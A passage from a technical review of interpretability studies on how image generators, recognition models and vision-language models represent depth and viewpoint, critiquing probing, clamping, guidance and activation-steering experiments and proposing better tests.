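Ding also tried changing the latent until a readout at block 6 reported the target direction α\*. At each step, the software computed the mismatch

$$L = 1 - \cos(\hat{\alpha} - \alpha^*)$$

and added its normalised gradient, scaled by a chosen strength, to the predicted noise. The readout moved towards the target and at one strong setting came within 10 degrees of it. The pictures kept their viewpoint. The spheres changed colour, and stronger guidance spoiled the floor and the lighting.

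Guidance can satisfy a readout without changing what the readout is supposed to measure. Ding fitted this readout on scenes with one red and one blue sphere, so it was not trained to ignore other colours, and guidance could easily satisfy it by repainting the spheres. *Readout Guidance* describes a similar failure, in which strong guidance produces cartoonish pictures that satisfy the readout. But it also shows guidance turning a tiger's head fully round to a new pose, using a readout that compared features across the whole grid and drew on several layers. *Diffusion Self-Guidance for Controllable Image Generation* (2023) likewise moves and resizes objects by guiding attention maps that cover the whole picture. So guidance can change geometry, at least for single objects and with a readout that covers enough of the picture.

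### Is the code in the wrong place?

Ding's explanation is that the code is located at the objects, while evidence spread over the floor, shadows and background determines the view. The spheres cover 5% of the latent but received 42% of the guidance gradient. The floor and background cover about 90% and received 52%, which is roughly a fourteenth as much per unit area as the spheres and was too little to change the perspective.

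These figures explain why the guidance failed, but they are weak evidence about how PixArt-α sets the view. The readout received only the spheres' activations, so the gradient was bound to concentrate on the spheres. If the readout had used the floor's activations, more of the gradient would probably have fallen on the floor.

Work on other generators makes the diagnosis more plausible. A code at a few positions can control what the model draws there. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that small diffusion transformers mark certain grid positions with a tag, and that a later attention head draws the right object at the tagged positions. Viewing direction, by contrast, has to be consistent across the floor, the shadows and both spheres.

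Edits that reach the whole picture can change its overall properties. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, generated pairs of pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from the same noise, using prompts that differed in one attribute, such as painting style or wetness. They then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads and other components in one run with those from the other. Replacing 32 of 1,375 components gave the picture the other attribute 86% of the time, as judged by a language model, compared with 13% for random components. None of the five attributes was the viewpoint, but *Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (2023) found that learned vectors in the prompt can change the view in Stable Diffusion. Those vectors also reach the whole picture, because the prompt influences every position through cross-attention.

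It's also possible that the floor's activations have their own direction code and that PixArt-α uses both codes to draw the view. Ding examined activations only at the spheres, so the experiments can't rule this out. If it's true, the code at the spheres doesn't control the view by itself, much as changing *v* alone had no effect on the toy network, but the two codes together may control it.

### Did inversion fix the view in advance?

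The coarse, slowly varying components of the starting noise largely determine a picture's global structure, according to *Colorful-Noise* (2026). Chen and colleagues also kept the starting noise fixed, and their objects still moved, but their noise was random, whereas Ding computed each starting latent to reproduce one render from one viewpoint. *There and Back Again* (2024) shows that inverted latents differ systematically from random noise, especially in smooth regions of the source image, and that this makes editing less effective. Excluding the eight poor reproductions may have added to the problem, because the remaining latents were those that most reliably reproduced their source renders.

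Starting too late is a less likely explanation for the clamping result, because the clamping began at noise level 800, where the noise in an ordinary latent outweighs the picture by more than 20 to 1. Viewpoint does seem to settle early in recent generators. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from Stable Diffusion's activations, and its answers about viewpoint improved relatively little between steps 6 and 21 of 28. *CAST* (2026) reports that the main layout is visible after about 11% to 21% of denoising in three other generators. Some of the guidance runs began later, at noise level 600, when more of the picture is already there.

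The most serious gap is that Ding reports no edit that turned the view from an inverted latent. Without one, we can't tell whether editing the plane has no effect on the view or whether no edit would have worked from these starting points.

### Was it the wrong plane?

As the crate network showed, an accurate probe can give a bad direction for editing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three language models with a range of directions

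$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the difference between two classes' average activations and Σ describes how activations vary within a class. A small λ gives a direction that separates the classes well, and a very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering favoured directions closer to the plain difference than probing did, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

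This objection is weak against the clamping, because Ding fitted the plane by predicting activations from the viewing direction. The plane therefore describes how activations change when the camera moves, much as the difference between averages does. The objection applies better to the guidance, which used a readout fitted to predict the viewing direction from activations.

The plane may still be incomplete, because it explains only 47% of the variation in the two spheres' combined activations and some of the rest also depends on direction. Clamping therefore creates activations that partly match the new view and partly match the old one, which no real picture produces. The plane also isn't unique. The plane Ding fitted to scenes with varied colours has an overlap of only 0.48 with the original (1 means identical), yet the original fits those scenes almost as well.

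### Are eight pictures enough?

If clamping turned the view in 31% of such pictures, the chance of seeing no turn in eight would be

$$0.69^8 \approx 0.05$$

so the sample makes a success rate much above a third unlikely. Ding took two renders from each scene, so the eight could come from as few as four scenes. If pictures of the same scene always behaved alike, that limit would rise to about 53%.

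No picture turned by more than about 7 degrees, and the sample is large enough to show that clamping doesn't usually work in this set-up, though it can't rule out occasional successes. All the scenes had two spheres on a chequered floor and came from a single model, so it's unclear how far the result extends.

### Why did the Stable Diffusion edits work?

| | Chen and colleagues | Ding |
|---|---|---|
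| Model | Stable Diffusion v1, a U-Net | PixArt-α, a transformer |
| Edited property | Depth, one value for each position | Viewing direction, one angle for the scene |
| Positions edited | All | About 1% |
| Layers edited | All 16 self-attention layers | Blocks 2 to 12 of 28 |
| Steps edited | First 3 of 15 | Every step from noise level 800 |
| Source pictures | The model's own | Computer renders |
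| Starting latent | Random noise | Inverted from the render |
| Result | Median depth error fell from 1.02 to 0.63 | View changed by at most about 7° |

The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues mostly moved existing depths around the frame, whereas Ding's edit required new sizes, shadows and floor perspective but changed only a few positions on the spheres. The number of positions changed seems the most likely reason for the different outcomes, followed by the inverted latents. The architecture may matter too, but neither study isolates its effect.

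Copying whole activations from one PixArt-α run to another could distinguish between most of these explanations. Researchers would invert two renders of the same scene, one from the original view and one from the target view. While regenerating the first render, they would replace its activations in blocks 2 to 12 with those from the second.

| Activations copied from the target view | What it would mean if the view turned |
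|---|---|
| All positions | An edit can overcome the inverted latent. |
| The two squares only | Ding's plane left out something important. |
| Everything except the spheres | The floor, shadows and background can set the view, as Ding believes. |

If copying every position failed, the test could not be used to judge any code. If it worked, the next step would be to fit a separate direction plane for each position and clamp them all. If the generated view then turned, that would mean the direction code controls the view when an edit changes enough of it.

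Two more experiments would cover the other differences. One would repeat the plane edits on pictures that PixArt-α generates from random noise, which removes inversion from the comparison. The other would confine the depth edit in Stable Diffusion v1 to 1% of the positions, in the middle of the object. If the object stayed where it was, that would suggest the two studies got different results mainly because they edited different amounts of the picture.

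Changing the prompt partway through generation could show when the view becomes fixed. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) does this for other concepts, adding a concept to the prompt at different steps to find when it stops having any effect. Running the same test on random and inverted latents would show whether inversion fixes the view sooner. But copying activations would be a more dependable test, because prompts give only crude control over viewpoint. *Camera Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Learning Viewpoint Tokens* (2026) reports that even the commercial generator Nano Banana often gets the viewpoint wrong when given a detailed description.

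## Removing depth from image-recognition models

Ding could look at PixArt-α's pictures to see whether the camera had turned, but recognition models don't produce pictures. A classifier outputs a label, and a self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2 outputs only features, which are of little use until another program processes them. To test whether such a model uses depth, researchers first have to decide what it might use depth for. For a classifier, the natural outcome to measure is its logits, the scores it gives to the possible labels. For CLIP, it is how closely a picture's features match those of its caption.

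Depth could well help a classifier. *DeFM* (2026) ran a depth estimator on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. From the depth maps alone, its model classified 71.7% of the images correctly, compared with about 87.2% for the best models given the colour photographs. Depth maps also preserve outlines, so silhouettes may account for much of that score. Even if depth is useful for classification, a given classifier may not use it.

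### A depth signal in ViT-B/16

In April 2026, Sanghavi tried to remove depth information from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to sort images into about 21,000 classes. Sanghavi made the depth labels from NYUv2's photographs of rooms by averaging the measured depth in each of a photograph's 196 patches and dividing by 10 metres. Linear probes then predicted each patch's label from its activation, with one probe for the model's input (layer 0) and one for each of its 12 layers.

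Training made depth modestly easier to read from the network. The best probe had an average error of 0.0875, or about 88 centimetres, compared with about 0.107 for an untrained copy. Sanghavi calls this a 23% reduction, but these figures give 18%. Comparing layer 8 in both networks gives 22%, because the untrained network's error at that layer was 0.1122.

Sanghavi also trained probes to detect whether a patch contains the edge of an object. These probes did best at layer 5, and Sanghavi concludes that the model works out local edges first and depth two to three layers later. But the depth probe's error was 0.0875 at both layer 5 and layer 8. Layer 8 did better only on root mean squared error (0.1220 versus 0.1222 at layer 5), and that difference is too small to show that the model works out edges before depth.

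Sanghavi tested whether the depth signal matters by projecting each probe's direction out of the activations and running the same probe again. As a control, Sanghavi removed ten random directions, one at a time.

| Layer | Error before | Probe's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1127 | 0.2850 | 0.1228 |
| 5 | 0.0875 | 0.2291 | 0.0874 |
| 6 | 0.0878 | 0.1305 | 0.0892 |
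| 8 | 0.0875 | 0.1601 | 0.0874 |
| 12 | 0.0992 | 0.2331 | 0.0992 |

Removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Sanghavi reports that removing random directions changed the error by less than 1%, but the change was 9% at layer 0 and nearly 2% at layer 6. The contrast between the probe's direction and random ones would appear in any network from which a linear probe can read depth, whether or not the network uses depth.

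### Why the error had to rise

A linear probe multiplies the activation *h* by its weights *w* and adds a constant *b*. Projecting out *w* gives

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

and the probe's new prediction is

$$w \cdot h' + b = w \cdot h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,\lVert w \rVert^2 + b = b.$$

The probe now outputs the same depth, *b*, for every patch of every photograph. This assumes that the probe doesn't rescale the activations first, which fits Sanghavi's description. Its error is then the average distance between *b* and the true depths. No constant has a lower average error than the median depth, so any probe that had a lower error than the median before the edit must get worse after it.

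The size of the rise in error depends on the value of *b*. At layer 6, the constant answer had an error of 0.1305. The probes for all layers were tested on the same patches, so using layer 6's constant at layer 8 would give the same error, a rise of 49% instead of 83%. Sanghavi suggests that the smaller rise at layer 6 means that depth is spread over several directions there. The simpler explanation is that the constant from layer 6's probe gave a lower error.

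The crate network shows that such a rise in probe error is weak evidence that a model uses depth. A probe on the idle number *v* predicts distances of 2, 5 and 8 metres perfectly. After *v* is projected out, the probe outputs 0 every time and its average error rises from 0 to 5 metres, but the network still draws every person at exactly the same height as before.

Sanghavi also removed the direction gradually and found that the error at layer 8 rose smoothly. If the probe had found an arbitrary direction unrelated to the model's own encoding of depth, Sanghavi argues, the error would have risen erratically. But removing a fraction α of the component along *w* changes a prediction *p* to

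$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha b$$

which is a straight line from the old prediction to the constant. For a true depth *y*, the error satisfies

$$\big|(1-\alpha)p + \alpha b - y\big| \le (1-\alpha)\,|p-y| + \alpha\,|b-y|$$

so at every strength the average error stays at or below a straight line between its starting and final values. It can't jump, whatever direction the probe has found.

The random directions don't fix this, because any probe is far more sensitive to its own direction than to a random one. Removing a random unit vector *r* changes the probe's prediction by −(*r* · *h*)(*w* · *r*). With 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity between *w* and *r* is typically about 0.04, so the prediction barely changes unless the activations extend very far along *r*.

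The last row of the table gives the clearest example. In the standard design, a vision transformer has an extra vector, the class token, which passes through the layers alongside the patches and collects information from them by attention. The model computes its label from the final value of this token. There is no more attention after layer 12, so the patches can't affect the label from that point on. Sanghavi's experiments cover only the patches, so the edit at layer 12 can't change any labels, even though it raises the probe's error by 135%.

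Sanghavi says at one point that the random directions rule out circularity, but correctly concedes in the paper's limitations that the experiment shows only that the probe depends on the direction, not that the classifier relies on depth to choose a label. Sanghavi adds that supporting a claim about classification would require measuring the effect on the logits.

The experiment doesn't show that the edit removed depth from the layer. A new probe might recover most of the depth information from the other 767 dimensions. Sanghavi recognises this and recommends a method such as LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use. Until someone has tried this, it would be risky to follow Sanghavi's suggestion that developers can compress the dimensions at right angles to the depth direction with little harm to geometric tasks.

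### Patching at one layer and reading at the next

Sanghavi's second experiment is better because it measures depth with a different probe from the one that supplied the direction. Sanghavi took 20 pairs of photographs with very different depths, patched from the first into the second along one layer's probe direction, and measured how far the predictions of later layers' probes moved towards the first photograph's depth. An effect of 1 means that the predictions moved all the way to that depth. Patching at layer 8 had an effect of 0.76 at layer 9, 0.40 at layer 10 and 0.18 at layer 12. Patching at layer 1 had an effect of only 0.12 at layer 2.

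By the definition used for the four claims, layer 8 passes its depth signal on. Sanghavi also argues that each layer partly works out depth again, because the effect declines, whereas it would stay near 1 if the model only carried the signal along.

That argument assumes that the probes at different layers read the same direction. Each layer adds its result to the existing vectors, so a patch at layer 8 reaches layer 9 even if layer 9 does not use it. If the patch adds an amount δ along layer 8's probe direction, the prediction at layer 8 shifts by δ‖*w*<sub>8</sub>‖. If layer 9 does not use the patch, the prediction there shifts by δ‖*w*<sub>9</sub>‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two probes' weights. With weights of equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.76, copying alone would make the shift at layer 9 0.76 times the shift at layer 8.

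A low value can result from the choice of probe, even if the model overwrote nothing. Suppose we patch *u* in the crate network and read distance from a second layer that copies both numbers. A probe on the copy of *u* would give an effect of 1, a probe on the average of both copies 0.5, and a probe on the copy of *v* 0. All three probes predict distance perfectly on ordinary photographs, and the network does the same thing in each case. Sanghavi could distinguish overwriting from the effect of probe choice by subtracting the shift that copying alone would produce from the measured shift.

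The photographs in a pair also differ in more than depth. A picture with very distant surfaces may show a long corridor, while one with very near surfaces may show a cluttered desk, so the patched component could carry some of these other differences between the scenes.

Researchers can score patching by its effect on a classifier's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes replacing an activation in an image classifier with one saved from a picture of a vacuum cleaner, then checking whether the "vacuum cleaner" logit rises enough to change the label. Sanghavi's patches could be scored the same way at any layer early enough for them to reach the class token.

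### What a depth predictor reads from DINOv2

DINOv2 encodes depth more clearly than most recognition models, but it has no labels to measure. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, asked which of its features matter for depth. They trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2's activations, with a collection of 32,000 concepts and about eight of them active at each position. If *Z* holds the strengths of the concepts, *D* their directions, and *W* the weights of a linear depth predictor, the predicted depth is approximately

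$$(ZD)\,W^T = Z\,(DW^T).$$

The term *DW*<sup>T</sup> gives each concept a weight in the depth prediction. Fel and colleagues ranked the concepts by this weight multiplied by the concept's average strength, and examined the top 100. They recorded how these concepts responded to photographs edited to suppress some picture cues and keep others, for example by blurring away shadows or filtering the picture to emphasise perspective lines.

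The concepts fell into three main groups. Some responded to converging lines and other signs of perspective, some to soft shading and cast shadows, and some to abrupt changes between coarse and fine detail, such as where a sharp object meets a blurred background. Others responded to a mixture of cues.

This is good evidence about what DINOv2's depth signal consists of. A linear predictor can get depth from DINOv2 by adding up responses to picture cues, so no single concept has to represent distance. But the grouping probably misses some cues. The edits that Fel and colleagues describe leave every object in place, so they can't isolate concepts that depend on height in the frame. Three unusually common concepts in the collection do encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture.

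The ranking shows which concepts the added depth predictor uses, which may differ from those DINOv2 uses. The weights *W* belong to the predictor, so a different predictor could produce a different ranking without any change to DINOv2. For example, in the crate network, a depth predictor trained on *v* alone would rank *v* first. A concept that is always active at the same strength can also rank high because it can contribute a lot to the average prediction, even though it can't help distinguish near from far.

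Fel and colleagues also ranked concepts for classification, and found that the classifier and the depth predictor often relied on largely different ones. This suggests that a linear classifier on top of DINOv2 makes little direct use of the depth concepts. DINOv2's earlier layers could still use depth to compute the features that the classifier uses.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2 with SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. They built one collection of concepts for the last layers of all three models, then looked for concepts that were active in only one. Those found only in DINOv2 included converging perspective lines, groups of objects at varying depths and surfaces that slope uphill. The researchers think this reflects DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent features across different crops of a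 picture. They didn't change any of the concepts, so their results show that the models encode different concepts but not whether the models use them.

Adding a depth predictor to an encoder creates a system that outputs depth. *DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2, trained one on top of its frozen encoder and reached state-of-the-art accuracy on most of the benchmarks it tested. Removing depth from the encoder's features would spoil that system's depth maps, because the predictor was trained to read depth from those features. The result would not show whether the encoder itself uses depth.

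### Networks trained to output depth

Researchers can test a network trained to output depth by editing a photograph and measuring how the predicted distances change. Van Dijk and de Croon did this with MonoDepth by pasting cars into images, then extended the test to three other networks. Of the four, one had learned from stereo pairs, two from video and one partly from labelled depths. All four could still roughly estimate a car's distance when only its vertical position in the image changed, but none of their estimates reflected a change in its size alone.

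Relying on height requires knowing where the horizon is. When van Dijk and de Croon imitated a camera tilt of up to 2 or 3 degrees by moving the crop as much as 30 pixels up or down, the horizon in MonoDepth's depth maps moved by only 71% of the true amount. A 30-pixel shift therefore leaves about 9 pixels uncorrected. The same error would put the distance estimate off by about 2 metres for the car in the earlier example, which is 15 metres away and whose wheels meet the road 70 pixels below the horizon.

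Those networks are now old, and at least one newer model, Depth Anything V2, does respond to size, as its results on rendered scenes showed. Newer models still make other mistakes. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that state-of-the-art depth models consistently misjudge depth in visual illusions, and *Photorealistic Phantom Roads in Real Scenes* (2025) describes failures on 3D street art, which is flat but painted to look deep. These failures show that the models depend on picture cues, but people misjudge the same paintings. A model that combined its cues sensibly to estimate distance could also be wrong when most of them indicate the same wrong distance.

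Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more revealing test in *Geometric Collapse*. They added lines to photographs that look like edges but don't fit the surfaces, the lighting or the order in which objects overlap. These lines changed the predictions of several kinds of depth network up to 3.2 times as much as random noise of equal energy did. A system that checked its cues against each other might have discounted such edges, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that current depth networks have no reliable way of doing so.

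Explaining why a depth network fails on a particular picture is harder. Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Proven*, audited eight models, including three sizes of Depth Anything V2. Their software labelled each badly estimated region with a likely cause, such as a reflection or a lack of texture. The labels matched the consensus of five human raters only about as often as expected by chance. To test the causes directly, Ali and colleagues edited the pictures, for example by adding texture to blank surfaces, and compared each labelled region with an unlabelled one of similar area, depth and initial error. Only one of the four tests, an exploratory one, supported its label.

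The label for reflections agreed well with hand-made annotations on two sets of real photographs but did worse than chance on synthetic images. Ali and colleagues think it was tracking gaps in the depth sensor's readings, which are common around mirrors and windows but don't exist in synthetic images. A depth probe can fail in the same way, by predicting its target from something that often occurs alongside it.

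### A removal test with its own outcome

Nobody appears to have removed depth information from a recognition model and measured how its labels change. Researchers could adapt the method Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, where they removed grammatical information and measured the effect on word prediction. For a classifier, researchers would erase depth information from the patch representations in a middle layer, run the remaining layers normally, and record the labels and logits. They would also train new probes on the later layers to check whether depth information had returned.

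Researchers should fit the eraser on images like those the classifier will process, because a depth direction found in images of rooms may not be the right one for close-ups of birds. ImageNet has no measured depths, but *DeFM* shows that researchers can produce depth pseudo-labels for the whole dataset.

Any large removal may damage classification, so the comparison matters more than the loss itself. If *A* is the accuracy after a removal, the quantity of interest is

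$$A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{depth}}.$$

Suppose a classifier gets 80% of pictures right, 78% after a control removal and 71% after removing depth. Then 7 of the 9 percentage points lost are specific to depth, compared with that control. Each control rules out a different explanation for the drop in accuracy.

| Control removal | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions, equal in number and variance | Losing that much information hurts, whatever it is about. |
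| The outline of the main object | The classifier needs to tell the object from the background. |
| Height in the frame | The classifier needs to know where each patch is. |
| Edges between objects | The classifier needs shapes but not distances. |

The object's outline is probably the most important thing to control for, because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually the nearest thing. Erasing depth would therefore erase much of the difference between the object and its background. Accuracy could then fall because the classifier could no longer separate the two, even if distance played no part in recognising the object.

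Depth also varies by class. People photograph insects from a few centimetres away and mountains from kilometres away, so an eraser fitted to distance in metres would remove some of what distinguishes the two classes. To avoid this, researchers could subtract each class's average activation and average depth before fitting the eraser. The eraser would then target only activity that varies with distance within a class.

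A classifier might use depth for only a few distinctions, so removing depth might barely change its overall accuracy. A more sensitive test would use pairs of classes, chosen in advance, that look alike but differ in real size, such as toy cars and real cars. If the classifier uses distance to judge size, removing depth should increase confusion within these pairs more than within equally similar pairs that don't differ in size. Patching could also test whether depth shifts the classification in the expected direction. Replacing the depth signal of a toy car photographed at one metre with that of a real car at twenty metres should raise the logit for a real car, and the reverse patch should lower it.

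For DINOv2, researchers could measure performance on one of its training tasks, predicting the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. They could erase depth from the visible patches and compare how much the predictions worsen with how much they worsen after each control removal. If DINOv2 uses depth for this task, the predictions should worsen most where depth helps determine what is hidden, such as where a floor continues behind a chair.

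## Depth judgements of vision-language models when cues conflict

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so a researcher can ask which of two objects is closer to the camera and mark the answer right or wrong. The answer is itself a depth judgement, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which mistakes a loss of depth information would cause. Classifiers and image generators are harder to test because a classifier's labels don't include distance and a generated room has no true distances to compare with.

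Most vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the picture into a grid of vectors. A small connecting network converts those vectors into image tokens, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. The model's answer comes from the activation at the last position of the input.

### Scenes in which size or height misleads

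Ordinary photographs are a poor test of depth judgement because cues such as height in the frame usually agree with actual depth. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the depth questions in two benchmarks by whether the farther object was higher in the frame. In CV-Bench-3D, it was higher in 60.5% of questions and lower in 10.8%, and in the rest the two heights were too similar to classify. Someone who always picked the lower object as the closer one would get about 75% right without judging distance.

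Every model that Min and colleagues tested did better when an object's height in the image suggested the correct answer than when it suggested the wrong one. Extra training on spatial questions did not reliably narrow this gap. Training on two million examples narrowed it from 34 percentage points to 3 for NVILA-Lite-2B on CV-Bench-3D, but widened it from 22 points to 37 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the other benchmark.

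Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, controlled apparent size as well as height. They rendered scenes with two simple shapes in a room with a chequered floor, 2.5 to 7 metres from the camera and at least a metre apart in depth. They set distance, apparent size and height in the frame independently, so a shape may float in mid-air or be unusually big for its distance. There are four sets of 500 scenes:

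- Cues agree: the closer shape looks larger and sits lower in the frame.
- Size misleads: the closer shape looks smaller, and height gives no information.
- Height misleads: the closer shape sits higher, and size gives no information.
- Cues uninformative: the closer shape is equally likely to look larger or smaller, and to sit higher or lower.

They also picked pairs of objects from SUN RGB-D, a collection of photographs with measured depth. Size and height both agree with the measured depth in 305 pairs, size misleads in 209, and height misleads in 144. For every pair, the model had to answer A or B, with the options in random order, so guessing scores 50%.

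All eleven models did much worse on the rendered conflicts. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time when the cues agreed, 50.2% when size misled and 42.8% when height misled. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B fell from 98.6% to 7.4% when height misled, so it nearly always chose the lower shape. Qwen3-VL-32B has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-VL-8B but did worse when size misled (34.6%). SpaceThinker, which had extra training in spatial reasoning, scored only 51.8% when size misled and 32.4% when height misled.

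The drop was much smaller on the photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 89.2% when the cues agreed, 77.5% when size was misleading, and 75.0% when height was misleading. Natural conflicts are less extreme, and photographs contain other cues that the rendered scenes lack.

Misleading height hurt performance more than misleading size in eight of the eleven models. Height is also the better guide to depth in photographs. In SUN RGB-D, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height, while the larger object was closer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. It therefore makes sense for a model trained on photographs to rely on height, and it's not obvious that it should stop when a shape floats in an artificial room. People might misjudge some of these scenes too, but Zou and Marttinen report no human scores.

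### Reading the depth order from the two objects

To find out whether the models encode the right order when they answer wrongly, Zou and Marttinen averaged the activations of the image tokens on each object. This gives two vectors, *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A linear probe then predicted which object was closer from the difference between them. If *v* is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the reading is

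$$z = v \cdot (c_A - c_B)$$

and a positive *z* means that A is closer. For the rendered scenes, they trained the probe on the set with uninformative cues, so it couldn't succeed by reading size or height alone.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe's accuracy on rendered scenes stayed above 97% in every layer of the language model. In scenes where height was a misleading cue, the probe was correct 99.0% of the time, while the model's answer was correct only 42.8% of the time. On photographs, the probe's accuracy was between 83% and 92%, depending on the layer.

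The probe needs the picture. When Zou and Marttinen replaced the photographs in which height was misleading with a grey image, but kept the same token positions, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3%. The probe also did equally well on combinations of objects that were absent from its training set, so it wasn't just learning that cups tend to be closer than sofas. But position still has some influence. In Gemma-4-12B, the probe was right on 99% of the rendered scenes in which height was misleading, but on only 32% when a grey image replaced them. That is well below chance, so the probe favours the lower object when the image is grey.

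A probe at the last position, from which the model computes its answer, could also predict the correct letter in up to 91.3% of rendered scenes, but a probe there for which object was closer did little better than chance. This is because the options were randomly ordered. "A" means the first object in half the questions and the second in the other half, so a representation of the letter contains no linear information about which object is closer.

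The gap between 99.0% and 42.8% looks like a model that knows the depth and ignores it. A simpler explanation is that the probe and the model weigh the same cues differently. Zou and Marttinen kept several valid cues in their rendered scenes, including fog that thickens with distance and a light at the camera. Suppose *f* is the difference in haze between the objects and *g* the difference in height, each +1 if it points to A as closer and −1 if it points to B. Suppose also that the model prefers A to the extent of

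$$f + 1.5\,g.$$

When A is closer and height misleads, *f* is 1 and *g* is −1, so the total is −0.5 and the model answers B. The probe was trained on scenes in which height was useless, so it learned to give *g* no weight and answers correctly from *f*. The model in this example uses haze in every answer, but gives it too little weight to get these scenes right.

The comparison therefore favours the probe, which had training examples from the same artificial world. It also does not establish what the signal represents. The probe may rely on haze and brightness, which are also picture cues. Rendering the scenes again without fog and with even lighting would show how much of the 99.0% depends on those cues. The photographs are better evidence on this point because nobody added fog to them, but their other cues are uncontrolled.

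### Writing the depth order back

Zou and Marttinen then tested whether the signal could change the answer. At one layer, they pushed the two objects' tokens in opposite directions along *v*:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha\, m\, \mathrm{sign}(z)\, v & \text{for tokens on A} \\ h - \alpha\, m\, \mathrm{sign}(z)\, v & \text{for tokens on B} \end{cases}$$

Here *m* is the average length of an activation at that layer and α sets the strength. The edit strengthens the probe's reading of whether A or B is closer. The method, called write-back, uses the probe's depth order and never the true depth of the scene under test, so it can at most replace the model's answer with the probe's.

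The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after write-back for seven of the models.

| Model | Rendered, height misleads | Rendered, size misleads | Photos, height misleads | Photos, size misleads | Photos, cues agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4 | 50.2 → 90.8 | 75.0 → 80.6 | 77.5 → 78.9 | 89.2 → 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.0 → 84.4 | 34.6 → 85.0 | 69.4 → 77.8 | 75.6 → 76.1 | 89.2 → 86.2 |
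| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0 | 42.0 → 83.6 | 46.5 → 61.8 | 53.1 → 65.1 | 86.2 → 85.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.2 → 48.6 | 44.2 → 73.2 | 54.9 → 53.5 | 66.5 → 68.4 | 84.6 → 84.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 → 32.2 | 39.0 → 44.8 | 63.2 → 63.2 | 70.8 → 70.8 | 87.5 → 87.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 → 37.6 | 43.2 → 51.8 | 39.6 → 38.2 | 60.3 → 52.6 | 85.2 → 78.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 → 57.0 | 32.6 → 53.4 | 52.8 → 47.2 | 64.1 → 57.4 | 86.9 → 78.0 |

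For Qwen3-VL-8B, the effect on rendered scenes is large, though it closes only about half of the gap between the model's answers and the probe's readings when height misleads. On photographs, the model gives three more correct answers out of 209 when size misleads, eight more out of 144 when height misleads, and four fewer out of 305 when the cues agree. The probe itself was right on only about 83% of the conflicts in photographs, which left little room for larger gains.

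In Gemma-4, write-back made the answers to photographs worse. Most of the new errors in Gemma-4-12B came in pairs where the probe had read the order correctly. The edit pushed towards the correct object but the model switched to the other one, so a direction from which a probe can read depth accurately does not always push the answer the right way. In Qwen3-VL-8B, when the cues agree, most of the new errors came from the probe reading the wrong order and the edit reinforcing it.

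For Qwen3-VL-8B, Zou and Marttinen compared write-back with several other changes to the same rendered scenes.

| Change | Size misleads | Height misleads | Cues agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 42.8 | 94.4 |
| Prompt telling the model to avoid the cues | 45.6 | 36.0 | 91.0 |
| Predicted depth map as extra input | 48.6 | 51.8 | 88.8 |
| Random direction on the two objects | 51.6 | 41.5 | 94.6 |
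| Depth direction at the answer position | 51.0 | 47.6 | 89.8 |
| Difference between average activations | 66.6 | 57.4 | 88.8 |
| Write-back | 90.8 | 71.4 | 99.6 |

The random directions show that the size of the edit doesn't explain its effect, and reversing the depth direction reversed the change in the answers. The effect also depends on editing the two objects. This dependence is less clear on photographs, because writing at the answer position raised accuracy from 75.0% to 77.8% when height was a misleading cue, half as much as write-back did.

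The probe's direction also worked better than the difference between averages. Savietto and colleagues found the opposite for colours and shapes. Probe directions can evidently work well for editing when the training set removes the obvious shortcuts.

These controls are good evidence that the direction controls the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B, but weaker evidence about how much the unedited model relies on it. With α at 1, the setting for rendered scenes, each object's tokens move by the length of an average activation, which is probably far more than a change in distance would move them. The method also computes *v* by dividing each probe weight by how much the activation component it multiplies varies between pairs. This is correct for reading activations, but when editing them it tends to change the components that hardly vary the most, and a dormant direction could lie in those components.

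Without any edits, the model's preference for one letter over the other varied only weakly with *z* on rendered scenes. On photographs it followed *z* quite well, though this may be because both correlate with height and size there. A cleaner test would render the same shape at 3 and 6 metres with the same apparent size and height, then swap the full activations of its tokens between the two scenes, so that every swapped value came from a real input. If the answer changed, the model would be using something that varies with distance, whether or not the probe had found it.

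### Replacing the image with a grey blank

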